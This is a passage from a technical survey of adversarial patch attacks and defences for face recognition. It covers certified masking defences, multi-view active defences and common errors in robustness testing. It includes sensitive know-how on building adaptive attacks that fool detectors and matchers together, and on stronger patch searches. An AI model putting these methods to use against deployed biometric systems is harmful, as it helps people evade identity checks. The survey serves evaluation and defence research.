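*PatchGuard* (2020) applies a related idea inside the network. Each internal feature depends on only a small part of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a limited number of features. The method looks for corrupted features and masks them before combining the rest into a decision. Restricting each feature to a small part of the image also limits accuracy on clean images. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) reports that the best earlier certified defences reached around 55% clean accuracy on ImageNet, while undefended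 models reached 80% to 90%.

### PatchCleanser's double masking

PatchCleanser works with any classifier, because it changes only the image. It uses a set of masks arranged so that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely:

1. Apply each mask in turn and record the model's answer. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, find the most common answer. For each mask that gave a different answer, keep that mask in place and add every mask in the set as a second one.
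3. If all the answers with a second mask agree with the first mask's answer, return it.
4. If no mask passes this test, return the most common answer from the first step.

Xiang and colleagues proved that this procedure always returns the right answer if the model correctly classifies the clean image under every possible pair of masks. Suppose this holds for a photo of Anna. The mask that covers the patch gives "Anna" in the first step, so the masks cannot all give the same wrong answer. If another mask leaves the patch visible and the model answers "Ben", one of the second masks covers the patch and changes the answer to "Anna", so "Ben" fails the test in step 3. If "Ben" is the most common answer, the mask that covers the patch is in the minority, but it passes the test because every second mask also gives "Anna", and the procedure returns "Anna" before it reaches step 4.

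This holds even if the attacker knows the model, the masks and the whole procedure. On ImageNet, with square patches covering 2% of the image, PatchCleanser had a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a certified accuracy of 62.1%.

To check the condition, a tester must know the right answer, so certification uses labelled test photographs. When a traveller reaches a gate, the system can't check whether that person's face meets the condition. Certified accuracy therefore only estimates the share of people the guarantee covers.

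### A 112-pixel face and a 24-pixel patch

The size of the masks depends on the image width n, the patch width p and the number of mask positions k along each axis. Xiang and colleagues calculate the step s between positions and the mask width w as

s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ and w = p + s − 1

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a 112-pixel face, a 24-pixel patch and six positions per axis, s is ⌈89/6⌉ = 15 and w is 24 + 15 − 1 = 38. The masks start at pixels 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 and 74, and any 24-pixel patch fits entirely inside at least one of them.

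The patch covers 4.6% of the image, but each mask hides 11.5%, and two masks that do not overlap hide 23%. The 36 masks form 666 different pairs, counting each mask paired with itself, and the model must recognise Anna under every pair. One pair might hide both eyes, and another the nose and mouth. Using more mask positions would allow smaller masks but require more computation. For an ordinary user, if the model gives the same answer under all 36 masks, recognition takes 36 passes through the network instead of one. Each mask for which the answer differs from the majority adds as many as 36 more.

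The model can be trained to tolerate the masks. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) trains its classifier on masked images, and the guarantee still holds because the masking procedure and the certification stay the same. RADAP's gains from training on partly hidden faces suggest that mask-aware training would help with face recognition too. With *CertMask*, the computation needed for certification grows in proportion to the number of masks rather than its square, but the paper leaves patches of unknown size to future work.

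### Accept or reject instead of a vote

Wang, Zhou and colleagues' survey of physical attacks on face recognition includes these patch certificates, but describes PatchCleanser as a defence for image classification. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to models that give an image several labels at once. An open-set system has no fixed list of labels, but verification has only two answers, accept and reject. PatchCleanser's proof works for any classifier, so it covers one that compares a face with Anna's stored photograph and accepts or rejects it. Anna is certified against dodging if her score stays above the threshold under all 666 pairs of masks, and Ben is certified against impersonating her if his score stays below it under all of them.

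An operator worried about only one kind of attack can use a simpler rule with a single round of masks. For access control, the system could accept a person only if the lowest of the 36 masked scores is above the threshold. If Ben wears a sticker to pass as Anna, at least one mask covers it completely. Under that mask his score depends only on his own face, so it should fall below the threshold and he is rejected. The proof requires only that Ben's unaltered face stays below the threshold under each of the 36 masks. The drawback is that Anna herself has to match under every mask, including any that hide her eyes.

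A watchlist could use the highest score instead. If Anna wears a sticker to avoid recognition, at least one mask removes its effect, and the system finds her as long as the rest of her face still matches. This would cause more false matches, because a stranger has 36 chances to pass the threshold. At a false match rate of one in 10,000 per masked comparison, the overall rate could be as high as one in 278, but the real increase would probably be smaller because the 36 scores are closely related.

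Each rule makes the opposite attack easier, but this may matter little at a gate where a failed match leads to a manual check. No published study appears to have measured certified accuracy for either rule on faces, so it is unclear how many genuine users the rules would reject.

### Wide frames and the single-patch assumption

Eyeglass frames cover little of the image but span most of its width. Suppose a pair fits in a box 90 pixels wide and 30 tall on a 112-pixel face. PatchCleanser lets a mask's width differ from its height, and with six positions per axis its formula gives masks of 93 × 43 pixels. Each mask hides 32% of the image, and two together can hide 64%, including the eyes, nose and mouth. Hardly any faces could be certified under double masking. The single-mask rules are more realistic because they never hide more than 32%.

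PatchCleanser also lets a defender treat the two sides of the frames as separate patches. If each side fitted into a 24-pixel square, the first round would need up to 666 pairs of masks instead of 36 single masks. Certification would have to consider up to four masks at a time, which together could hide as much as 46% of the image. The assumption matters in practice, since PatchCleanser did far worse against glasses than against stickers in RADAP's tests.

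Levine and Feizi's vertical strips work even less well against glasses. Frames 90 pixels wide would touch 99 of the 112 strips, enough to overturn any lead. Horizontal strips would do better, since frames 30 pixels tall would touch only 39 of them. But the model would need to recognise most people from strips ten pixels tall, many showing little more than forehead or chin.

A simpler solution is to hide a fixed band around the eyes in every image, which is possible because the faces are aligned. No pattern inside that band could then affect the embedding. But the system would have to recognise everyone from the rest of the face, even people without glasses, and the band would not protect against a patterned mask over the mouth.

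All these proofs also start from an already aligned image. Real glasses could mislead the step that locates the eyes, causing the system to rotate or scale the face incorrectly. That would move pixels outside the patch as well, and no patch certificate described here covers such a change.

### Generated faces against certified and adversarially trained models

*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) tested an attack that creates a new face instead of adding faint noise or an accessory. The new face looks like someone else, often of a different gender or ethnicity from the target, but the model accepts it as the target. The researchers tried the attack on Paik and colleagues' certified model and four adversarially trained models from RobFR, using LFW and a false match rate of one in 1,000.

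The table also includes a conventional impersonation attack, which makes small changes to an existing photograph. "With queries" means the attacker used similarity scores from the target model, and "transferred" means the attacker used only a different model. The ranges cover five kinds of generated face.

| Model | Genuine pairs matched | Generated faces accepted, with queries | Generated faces accepted, transferred | Altered photographs accepted |
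|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, PGD-trained | 38.9% | 0% | 0.5–4.0% | 2.3% |
| CosFace, PGD-trained | 28.5% | 0% | 0.2–1.2% | 1.6% |
| ArcFace, TRADES | 12.8% | 0% | 0.9–12.2% | 1.7% |
| CosFace, TRADES | 51.9% | 0% | 0.4–2.2% | 3.7% |
| Certified model | 84.0% | 75.7–91.2% | 11.6–39.3% | 25.5% |

The adversarially trained models stopped the attacks much better than the certified model did, but at thresholds where they also rejected 48% to 87% of genuine pairs. It is fairer to compare the models at thresholds where they accept similar numbers of genuine users. With a looser threshold, the PGD-trained ArcFace model matched 84.2% of genuine pairs, and transferred faces succeeded 9% to 40% of the time, almost the same as against the certified model. At that threshold, it also wrongly accepted 7.2% of ordinary pairs of different people, compared with 0.1% for the certified model. The paper does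 not report results for the query-based attack at the looser threshold.

The researchers suggest that adversarially trained models produce an unusual distribution of similarity scores, which misleads an attacker who relies on them. The results fit this explanation, since using queries rather than transfer made the attack less successful against those models but more successful against the certified one.

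None of these successful attacks contradicts Paik and colleagues' theorem. Their certificate covers changes to a particular photograph only up to a certain size, called the radius. The altered photographs that fooled the certified model differed from the originals by an average L2 distance of 6.7. For each of those pairs, the radius must be smaller than the change that fooled the model. A generated face is a new image, with no original photograph to measure from. The theorem can certify it too, but the certificate would only guarantee that the model also accepts slightly altered copies of the face as the target.

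## Does taking further views of the face help?

The defences described so far use a single image of the person at the camera, so an attacker's pattern only has to work from one angle. *Embodied Active Defense* introduced EAD, a method that chooses a series of viewing angles and combines the information from them. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) extended it to REIN-EAD in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*. In simulation, both methods stopped most attacks, including glasses designed to work from several angles, without reducing clean accuracy. Neither has been tested on faces in front of a real camera.

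### From one view to the next

EAD works in a loop:

1. The camera takes an image of the face.
2. An ArcFace network computes its embedding.
3. A second network, a transformer, reads this embedding together with those from all earlier views and produces a combined embedding. This is the system's running estimate of who the person is.
4. A small policy network uses the same information to decide how far to turn the camera sideways (yaw) and up or down (pitch).
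5. The camera moves and the loop starts again. After the last view, the system compares the combined embedding with the stored one.

In symbols,

(yₜ, bₜ) = f(oₜ, bₜ₋₁), aₜ ~ π(bₜ), sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + aₜ

where oₜ is the image at step t, bₜ is what the system has gathered so far, yₜ is the combined embedding, aₜ is the movement and sₜ is the camera's position. As an illustration, suppose Ben's glasses give him a similarity of 0.40 to Anna in the first view. The combined score might fall to 0.30 after the second view and 0.15 after the fourth, which is below EAD's threshold of 0.24.

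A system free to move anywhere could learn to look from an angle where the glasses are out of sight. To prevent this, the researchers limited yaw to 0.35 radians (about 20°) in either direction and pitch to 0.25 radians (about 14°). A flat pattern turned by 20° still looks 94% as wide as it does from the front, so it stays in the camera's view.

### Training the recognition and movement parts

The ArcFace network stays frozen, and only the transformer and the policy network learn. Training both from scratch at once was unstable, because a transformer that cannot yet recognise anyone gives the policy network useless feedback. The researchers therefore trained the transformer first, on views from random camera movements, and then trained the two together. They trained on 2,500 people and put patches on 40% of the data.

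EAD's training patches are random coloured noise, which takes almost no computation to produce. To train the policy network, the researchers used an image generator that can calculate how a small camera movement would change each pixel. This let them follow the gradient from the recognition error back to the movement that caused it.

According to their analysis, this teaches the camera to choose the view that most reduces uncertainty about the person's identity at the next step:

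maximise H(y | bₜ₋₁) − H(y | bₜ₋₁, oₜ)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The analysis assumes unlimited data and model capacity, and a different loss from the one used for faces, so it explains the method's aim better than it predicts how the trained system behaves.

### What REIN-EAD changes

Yang, Wu and colleagues found that EAD often returned to views it had already seen, because it planned only one step ahead. REIN-EAD plans over up to 16 views instead of four and learns by reinforcement learning, which means trying movements and receiving a reward for good ones. The reward at each step is

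rₜ = L(yₜ₋₁) − γ·L(yₜ)

where L is the recognition loss and γ is 0.95. If a new view lowers the loss from 2.0 to 1.2, the reward is 2.0 − 0.95 × 1.2 = 0.86. If the next view raises it to 1.6, the reward is −0.32. Added up with the usual discount for later steps, the rewards depend only on the first loss and the last. A movement that doesn't help immediately can therefore still pay off if it leads to a better final estimate.

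Reinforcement learning doesn't need a gradient through the camera's movements, so a developer could in principle train REIN-EAD with a real camera. For faces, however, Yang, Wu and colleagues trained it in the same simulation as EAD to keep the comparison fair.

They also replaced the random noise with patches optimised with PGD against the frozen network. They generated these once, before training, which took about 20 minutes on eight GPUs for some 50,000 training examples, but DOA has to compute new attacks throughout training. Total training time was 188 GPU-hours for REIN-EAD, 175 for EAD and 376 for their version of DOA.

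### Faces rebuilt from photographs

Testing a moving camera requires pictures of each person from many angles. The researchers created such a set, CelebA-3D, by fitting a 3D face generator, EG3D, to celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset. The rendered views had an average ArcFace similarity of 0.58 to the original photographs, so they mostly preserved identity, though far from perfectly.

The researchers measured clean accuracy on 2,000 pairs and attack success on 100 pairs for each goal. The patterned glasses covered 8% of the image. Of the four white-box attacks, MIM and EoT optimise pixels directly, while GenAP and 3DAdv use an image generator to search for a pattern. 3DAdv is the hardest test because it optimises the pattern over head and camera angles of up to 15°.

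The table shows 3DAdv's success rates and the worst result among the adaptive attacks. "Trained on attacks" means the segmenter learned from optimised patches instead of random noise.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | 3DAdv, impersonation | 3DAdv, dodging | Worst adaptive, impersonation | Worst adaptive, dodging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 89–98% | 89–98% | 100% | 100% |
| JPEG compression | 90.0% | 93.0% | 88.0% | 100% | 100% |
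| Local gradients smoothing | 83.5% | 30.6% | 77.9% | 48.8% | 78.9% |
| SAC | 86.8% | 64.6% | 78.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| PatchZero | 87.6% | 45.8% | 57.1% | 92.9% | 90.0% |
| SAC, trained on attacks | 80.6% | 22.1% | 85.9% | 51.7% | 85.9% |
| PatchZero, trained on attacks | 85.9% | 27.3% | 20.4% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| DOA | 79.6% | 89.9% | 95.5% | 96.6% | 95.5% |
| EAD | 90.5% | 7.2% | 13.7% | 9.4% | 22.1% |
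| REIN-EAD | 89.0% | 7.4% | 13.5% | 7.4% | 14.4% |

(For the undefended model, the published tables disagree about which goal had the 89% and which the 98%.)

EAD and REIN-EAD did much better than the other defences, especially against adaptive attacks. The two did about equally well against 3DAdv, where a 7% success rate means seven successful attacks. The other three white-box attacks fooled each of them at most about 5% of the time. Attacks built using other models or repeated queries to the target succeeded at most about 7% of the time.

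How well SAC works depends on the attacker's goal. Training it on attacks made it better at finding the glasses, which stopped many impersonations. But the trained version also covered the eyes and nose more often, so dodging remained easy. The comparison omits RADAP, whose segmenter was designed for irregular shapes such as glasses, and tests DIFFender only on objects.

### Clean accuracy and the threshold

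EAD's clean accuracy did not fall, which is unusual for a defence. The extra views are probably the reason, since an undefended ArcFace model given several random views reached 90.4%, almost the same as EAD.

All these accuracies are low for modern face recognition. In another test, where yaw and pitch varied together by up to 15°, the undefended model reached 98.4% and EAD 99.3%, so accuracy depends heavily on the test pairs.

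The low accuracy also makes the attack results harder to apply to a secure gate. The researchers used the threshold that gave the highest accuracy. If REIN-EAD's errors divide evenly between false accepts and false rejections, it wrongly accepts about 11% of pairs of different people at that threshold, around 1,000 times NIST's limit. A secure gate would need a stricter threshold, so its dodging rates would probably be higher than those in the table.

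### More views, or better use of them?

Part of EAD's advantage could come simply from having several pictures, while the other defences have one. The researchers tested this by adding its parts one at a time. The table gives impersonation success rates.

| System | MIM | 3DAdv |
|---|---|---|
| One view, undefended | 100% | 98.0% |
| Random views, ordinary ArcFace | 4.2% | 76.8% |
| Random views, trained transformer | 18.1% | 30.8% |
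| Chosen views, trained transformer | 3.1% | 11.3% |
| EAD, with noise patches in training | 4.1% | 7.2% |
| REIN-EAD, before adding PGD patches | 2.1% | 12.8% |
| REIN-EAD, complete | 2.1% | 7.4% |

Random views were enough to defeat MIM, which optimises the pattern for a single view, but they barely helped against 3DAdv. Learning how to combine the views helped most against 3DAdv, followed by learning which views to take. Training on patches helped less. The last few rows differ by only four to six pairs, so their exact order is uncertain.

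More views do not always help. EAD's clean accuracy rose at first but declined once the model took more than the four views it had trained with, so an operator could not improve an existing model just by letting the camera run longer.

Protection against dodging also depended on the size of the glasses. With 3DAdv glasses covering 10% of the image, the size used in training, dodging succeeded against REIN-EAD 14.6% of the time. At 12%, the rate rose to 34.0%, slightly worse than the 30.6% for PatchZero trained on attacks. The researchers did not test cloth masks, which cover about twice that area.

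### What could the adaptive attacker optimise through?

An adaptive attacker has to fool a system whose next image depends on its response to the last one. The researchers tried four approaches: averaging the attack over random movements within the permitted angles, attacking the transformer's running estimate, trying to make the policy network keep the camera still, and following the gradient through the complete loop. The table compares these with ordinary 3DAdv, which does not account for the defence.

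| Attack | EAD, dodging | EAD, impersonation | REIN-EAD, dodging | REIN-EAD, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 3DAdv | 13.7% | 7.2% | 13.5% | 7.4% |
| Average over permitted angles | 22.1% | 8.3% | 8.2% | 4.2% |
| Transformer only | 10.1% | 1.0% | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| Keep the camera still | 16.8% | 9.4% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| Complete loop, four views | 15.8% | 7.3% | not run | not run |

Following the true gradient through EAD's loop was less effective at dodging recognition than averaging over angles. The researchers suggest that the gradients became too small or too large as they passed through the loop. If so, the result reflects a difficulty with this attack, and a different search method might find stronger patterns.

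The REIN-EAD results are more suspicious. Every adaptive attack in the table did worse than ordinary 3DAdv. An attacker who knows the defence can always use the ordinary pattern, so these attacks did not find the most damaging patterns. Yang, Wu and colleagues separately report a worst case of 14.4% for dodging, but that is only slightly higher than the 13.5% for an attacker who ignores the defence.

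The researchers also never tested REIN-EAD against an attack through its complete loop. Attacking four views needed nearly 90 GB of graphics memory. They reduced this by recalculating intermediate results, but still could not extend the attack to 16 views. An attacker with more computing power might manage it. The team has released its code, trained models and attacked test images in a public repository, thu-ml's *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, so other researchers can try stronger attacks.

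### Patterns built for many angles

The method does not rule out a pattern that works from every permitted angle. 3DAdv's range of 15° covers most of the camera's movement, and its glasses still fooled the ordinary ArcFace model in 77% of attempts with random views. Real attackers already need patterns that work despite small head movements, so designing for a wider range is a natural next step.

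Letting the camera move further might make attacks harder, but tests on objects suggest that this is not enough. With scanned 3D objects, REIN-EAD could look from up to 90° to either side, yet an attack averaged over the permitted angles still succeeded 29% of the time. Those tests used larger patches and a different task, so the figure does not carry over directly to faces.

Further views also cannot show what an accessory hides from every angle. In one of REIN-EAD's failures, a patch covered the face of a green doll, and the system kept identifying the doll as broccoli however it moved. A cloth mask poses a similar problem because turning the head by 20° does not uncover the mouth.

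### From a simulated camera to a real one

All the face results come from rendered heads with a digital pattern pasted onto a flat surface. The simulated camera turns exactly as instructed, while the expression and lighting stay the same. Real images would add blur, shadows and changing expressions. Real images might also contain more useful information, because EG3D had to infer each head's shape from a single photograph, while a real side view shows the person's actual profile.

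Who controls the movement matters too. A motorised door camera could change the viewing angle itself, but with a phone or a fixed camera, the person would have to turn. An attacker could then turn less than requested and stay within the range where the pattern works best. The system would need to measure the head's angle and refuse to continue if it was wrong, which was not necessary in the simulation.

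Most of the delay would come from moving between views, not from computation. Yang, Wu and colleagues report 11.5 milliseconds per decision, including 8.1 for the ArcFace network but excluding movement. The 11.5 milliseconds appear to cover one view, so 16 views would take about 0.2 seconds on the same desktop graphics card, and probably longer on a phone. If each turn took half a second, 16 views would need about eight seconds of movement, while EAD's four views would need about two.

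The method suits access control best, because people who want to be let in have a reason to cooperate. But a system that can ask someone to turn their head can often ask them to take off their glasses instead. Extra views are more useful where that request is impractical, such as at an unattended door used by people who need their glasses to see.

The operator of a watchlist camera cannot request another view without alerting the person, although video of someone walking past may capture several angles by chance. In the closest test, the transformer with random views still let 31% of 3DAdv impersonations through. The researchers report no matching figure for dodging, which is the more likely goal against a watchlist. An uploaded passport photograph or a single stored image provides only one view. A generator could render another, but it would copy the adversarial pattern along with the face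 and add no new evidence about who the person is.

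## How far can the reported robustness and accuracy be trusted?

An attack can fail because the defence works or because the tester searched badly, so a better attack may push robust accuracy below the published figure. This has happened often. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) recall in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* that misleading gradients have made weak defences look robust, and that adaptive attacks have broken defences that had passed their own evaluations. Clean accuracy is also open to doubt, because it depends on the threshold, how the system crops the face and the quality of the test photographs.

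### When the gradient gives the attacker nothing to follow

Most published attacks follow the gradient of the loss. Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes that gradient zero, random or misleading without removing the patterns that would fool the network.

If a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 32, pixel values of 120 and 121 both become 128, so the calculated gradient is zero and PGD doesn't change the pixel. Raising the value from 120 to 150 does change the network's input, because 150 rounds to 160. Patterns that fool the network still exist, but PGD can't find them with a gradient of zero.

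The usual remedy is to replace the step that has no useful gradient with an approximation. If g is the defence's processing step, the attacker runs the real g on the image but uses a smooth substitute h to calculate the gradient:

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ J_h(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z), y), at z = g(x)

J_h is the matrix of h's derivatives. For rounding, h(x) = x works well, because rounding never moves a pixel by more than 16 levels. The same choice works badly for a defence that covers suspicious regions, because the attacker learns from it how to mislead the matcher but not how to keep the region from being covered. The tester then needs a smooth version of the covering rule, like the one in RADAP's adaptive test.

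Defences that use randomness call for a different technique. Expectation over transformations (EOT), which *Adversarial Camouflage* describes as the standard way to make patterns survive a camera, optimises one pattern over many random changes t, such as rotations, scalings and changes of light:

max over δ of the average over t of L( f(t(x + M·δ)), y )

The same averaging works against a defence that randomly resizes or shifts the image. Suppose the useful part of the gradient at one pixel is 0.2 and the random resizing adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. One draw then gives the right direction 58% of the time, the average of 30 draws 86% of the time, and the average of 100 draws 98% of the time. A tester who takes one draw per step may therefore report robustness that disappears when the attack averages more draws.

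A white-box attack that does worse than a transfer attack suggests gradient masking, as does an adaptive attack that does worse than an ordinary one, which happened with REIN-EAD. An attack that uses no gradients is another useful check, because a zero gradient would not hinder it. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) designed a forehead patch this way, by trial and error, using only the similarity scores from at least 10,000 queries.

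### Two early patch defences

Digital watermarking, proposed in 2018, relied on the observation that a network's decision about a patched image depends on one dense cluster of pixels, while its decision about an ordinary image depends on pixels scattered more widely. The defence found such clusters and removed them. Local gradients smoothing followed a year later. It measured how abruptly the brightness changed within small blocks of the image and suppressed the most abrupt ones. (The gradients in its name are these changes in brightness, not the gradients of the loss.)

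Both methods did well against patches designed without considering the defence. Chiang and colleagues then tested them on ImageNet classifiers against an attacker who optimised the patch with the defence in mind, and both failed. The dense clusters and abrupt changes that the methods detect are apparently typical of patches not designed to avoid them, but a patch can work without them. Local gradients smoothing also failed on faces in RADAP's adaptive test.

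The original tests accurately measured how well the defences handled patches that already existed, but they provide little evidence about patches designed later.

### What must an adaptive test include?

When a system has a detector and a matcher, the attack needs one objective that covers both. For impersonation, a suitable objective is

max over δ of min( s − τ, κ − d )

where s is the attacked face's similarity to the victim, τ is the verification threshold, d is the suspicion score and κ is the detector's limit. The attack succeeds only if the result is positive. For dodging, τ − s replaces s − τ. A simple sum of the two margins would be a poor substitute. If the pattern beats the threshold by 0.30 but exceeds the detector's limit by 0.10, the sum is a healthy 0.20, yet the detector catches the attack. The minimum is −0.10, which directs the search towards the part that is failing. The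 tester also has to put the two scores on comparable scales.

The test should cover dodging and impersonation separately, because a defence can stop one but not the other. For example, rectangle training on the infrared model hindered impersonation with worn glasses but hardly affected dodging.

The search also has to run long enough. *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) gives 20 to 200 as the usual number of steps. The step size matters too, since 20 steps of two brightness levels can move a pixel by only 40 levels, while the pixels of a printed frame may need to go from black to white. It is safer to plot the success rate against the number of steps and continue until the curve flattens.

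Restarting the search for an adversarial patch also affects how robust a model appears. When Kaznacheev and colleagues restarted their search from a blank patch at regular intervals, the best patch dodged an ArcFace model in 80.7% of simulated attempts, compared with 58.0% without restarts. A tester who left out the restarts would have concluded that the model was about twice as robust as it was.

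Their search also did worse when it had more patches to choose from. The success rate fell to 70.1% when they allowed colours, not just greys, and to 65.4% when they dropped the requirement that the patch be symmetrical. Every grey, symmetrical patch is still available under the looser rules, so a perfect search would have done at least as well. The rates fell because a larger space is harder to search, and a defence tested that way would have seemed more robust than it was.

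The tester should fix the threshold before running any attack, using clean photographs processed with the same alignment, filtering and masking as in the deployed system. A tester who chooses it afterwards can pick the value that best separates the attacked images from the genuine ones, which no operator can do.

### A ready-made set of attacked faces

Full attacks are slow, and a developer may need to repeat them for every new version of a model. Zhang and Sun therefore built RobFace, a fixed set of attacked images that a developer can run through a model like any other test set. For adversarial glasses, they constructed it as follows:

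1. Take 6,000 pairs of photographs and attack one photograph in each pair, using the gradients of a single model.
2. Save a new version each time the attack becomes more damaging, so that the collection runs from weak attacks to strong ones. This gave about 600,000 candidates.
3. Measure the robust accuracy of five other models with full PGD attacks.
4. Use a genetic algorithm to select a small subset on which the models' scores correlate as closely as possible with those robust accuracies. The selection also favours images that fool many models and separate the models clearly.

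The final set for glasses has 2,334 images. Other sets cover face masks, norm-bounded noise, age, pose, lighting and lens distortion.

Across nine models, the correlation between the RobFace score and the results of the full attack was 0.90 for glasses, 0.92 for L-infinity noise, 0.97 for L2 noise and 0.99 for face masks. The full attack on FaceNet took almost three hours on average for each kind of change, while RobFace took 25 seconds.

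The correlation depended on the spread of weak and strong attacks. For glasses, it fell to 0.19 when random patterns replaced the candidates from step 2.

A high correlation means that the test ranks and spaces the models much as a full attack would, but the scores can still differ, and for lighting changes they visibly did. The nine models were ordinary, and five of them had been used to select the images. RobFace may be less reliable for defended models, because its images are fixed and can't be adapted to a defense. A filter that disrupts the patterns in those images would raise the score without stopping an attacker who knows about the filter.

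Developers can also train on the test images. When Zhang and Sun fine-tuned a model on the public images, its score for glasses rose from 0 to 0.98. It scored 0.52 on a fresh selection, and they interpret this as a real gain from a kind of adversarial training. Even 0.52 may be too high, since the fresh selection came from the same pool of candidates. The suite seems most useful for quickly comparing ordinary models before running a full attack on the best ones.

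### From the image file to a worn pattern

Tong and colleagues argued that a model should be at least as robust in the real world as in simulation because a real attacker faces more constraints, but recent trials give mixed support for this claim.

Kaznacheev and colleagues printed their patch and filmed ten people walking towards the camera while wearing it, for a minute indoors and a minute outdoors. The comparison below uses LFW.

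| Model | Simulated success | Worn, indoors | Worn, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, used to design the patch | 80.7% | 63.4% | 65.5% |
| FaceNet, not used in the design | 86.4% | 92.0% | 96.0% |

The patch was less effective against ArcFace when people wore it than in simulation, and more effective against FaceNet. But the two tests defined success differently. In simulation, the attack succeeded if the similarity between two photographs of the same person fell below the threshold. In the worn test, it succeeded in each video frame where the model matched the wearer to the wrong person in a database of thousands. A database that large gives a face altered by the patch many more chances to resemble a stranger's.

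Anything on the forehead can also easily disrupt FaceNet. In simulation, a plain grey rectangle made 15.9% of its comparisons fail, and a picture of someone else's forehead made 68.2% fail. The published results include no test of a person wearing a plain patch, so they do not show how much of the 96% came from the optimised pattern. Still, they show that actual robustness could be lower than the simulated figure.

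Face paint produced a much larger gap in the other direction. For the strongest pattern in *Adversarial Camouflage*, average accuracy across ten models was 26% when an image generator applied the paint and 80% when 20 people wore it. Part of this gap arose because the physical test was easy. All of a person's photographs were taken on one day in good light, and the thresholds were tuned to that session. The simulation ranked the tested patterns in the same order as the physical test, so it was a better guide to their relative strength than to how often each would work.

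A commercial camera adds processing that the tester cannot inspect. Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, had five volunteers hold a phone displaying a pattern near their mouths. Their best method prevented recognition by the camera in 56% of trials, compared with 24% to 28% for three older attacks. Smoothed patterns worked more often than unsmoothed ones (56% against 48%), although the researchers had expected smoothing to be unnecessary on a phone screen, unlike in print.

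None of these three trials included a defence. The test with worn infrared glasses gives more direct evidence about a defended model, but only three people wore them.

### The same photographs, cropped differently

Parlayıcı and colleagues studied facial privacy tools, which add faint changes to a photograph so that face recognition will not match it to the person in it. These tools are a form of dodging attack, so the same testing mistakes can affect research on defences.

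A re-evaluation examined how success had been measured for 13 published methods. Only one, from 2021, had been tested with the face detection and alignment steps that deployed systems use. For the later methods whose test procedure was documented, the network had been given the whole photograph, a box around the face or, in one case, images that were already aligned.

The researchers then scored the same files as whole photographs and as aligned faces, using 1,000 photographs and averaging over four recognition models. MI-FGSM, a common iterative attack, succeeded 54.8% of the time on the whole photographs and 24.4% on the aligned faces. The success rate of their own earlier method, which concentrates its changes on the face, fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%.

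In a test on a smaller sample that added the steps of a real system one at a time, the change in resampling weakened MI-FGSM by 26.6 percentage points and cropping by only 4.7. Alignment enlarges the face by about 28% compared with shrinking the whole photograph, so the network samples the pattern at different points. Moving the sampling points by just half a pixel of the network's input weakened the attack by 55.5 points against one model.

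That sensitivity could easily make an ineffective defence look successful. A filter that only shifted the image by half a pixel would seem to stop most of these attacks. But when Parlayıcı and colleagues optimised the attacks through the alignment step, MI-FGSM's success on aligned faces rose from 24.4% to 74.6%. The 24.4% figure was low because of a mismatch between the attack and the system, which an informed attacker can correct.

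Accessory patterns are probably less sensitive to small shifts, because designers often make them coarse enough to survive printing. Restricting MI-FGSM to coarser patterns reduced the loss caused by a half-pixel shift from 31.2 points to 0.4.

### One threshold, opposite errors

Ten of the 13 methods also used the same four thresholds, one for each recognition model. These thresholds date back to at least 2021 and are supposed to give a false match rate of 1%. Parlayıcı and colleagues checked them on 500 clean photographs and found rates of 0.8% to 2.0% on aligned faces but 2.3% to 5.4% on whole photographs. The network scores photographs of different people as more similar when backgrounds and framing are included, so whole photographs need a higher threshold.

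For MobileFace, one of the four models, the inherited threshold was 0.302 and the correct one for whole photographs was 0.402. Suppose a pattern produces a similarity of 0.35. At the inherited threshold, the system accepts the match, so a dodging attack fails and an impersonation attack succeeds. At the correct threshold, the system rejects the match, so both results reverse. A threshold that is too low makes a model look more robust to dodging and less robust to impersonation than it is.

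The effect on the kinds of results that papers publish is large. The researchers reran two impersonation methods that hide their changes in make-up. With thresholds suited to whole photographs, the methods' success rates fell from 30.2% to 14.1% and from 31.6% to 14.7%.

They recommend reporting the average shift in similarity as well as the success rate. A success rate hardly changes when nearly all attacks fail or nearly all succeed, so it can hide a real difference. Over a range of attack strengths, the gap in MI-FGSM's success rate between the two cropping methods varied by a factor of 8.2, while the underlying shift in similarity varied by a factor of only 1.34.

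### What does 99% accuracy on LFW mean at a strict gate?

LFW accuracy is usually measured at the threshold that produces the fewest errors on the test pairs. Choosing the threshold this way gives equal weight to accepting a stranger and rejecting a rightful user, but a gate has to keep false matches extremely rare. That requires a higher threshold, at which a small loss of accuracy can mean that many more rightful users are rejected.

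One can estimate the size of the effect with a simple model in which the similarity scores of same-person pairs and different-person pairs form two bell curves of equal width. The accuracy at the best threshold determines how far apart the curves are, and that distance determines how many same-person pairs are rejected at NIST's limit of one false match in 10,000.

| Accuracy at the best threshold | Rightful users rejected at one false match in 10,000 |
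|---|---|
| 99.7% | 4% |
| 99.5% | 8% |
| 99.0% | 18% |
| 91.3% | 84% |

In this example, a defence that lowers accuracy only from 99.7% to 99.0% more than quadruples the rejections. Real scores do not follow bell curves exactly, so the calculation is only approximate. For RobFR's PGD-trained ArcFace model, which has an accuracy of 87.7%, it predicts a rejection rate of 78% at one false match in 1,000, while the measured rate was 61%. The prediction was too high, but it was closer than the roughly 12% that the accuracy alone would have suggested.

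LFW's standard pairs are too few to measure a very low false match rate. Only 3,000 of them show different people, so a model that made no false matches on them could still falsely match one in 1,000 pairs of different people. Comparing every LFW photograph with every other gives about 87.5 million pairs, enough to set a stricter threshold, although the pairs are not independent because each photograph appears in thousands of them.

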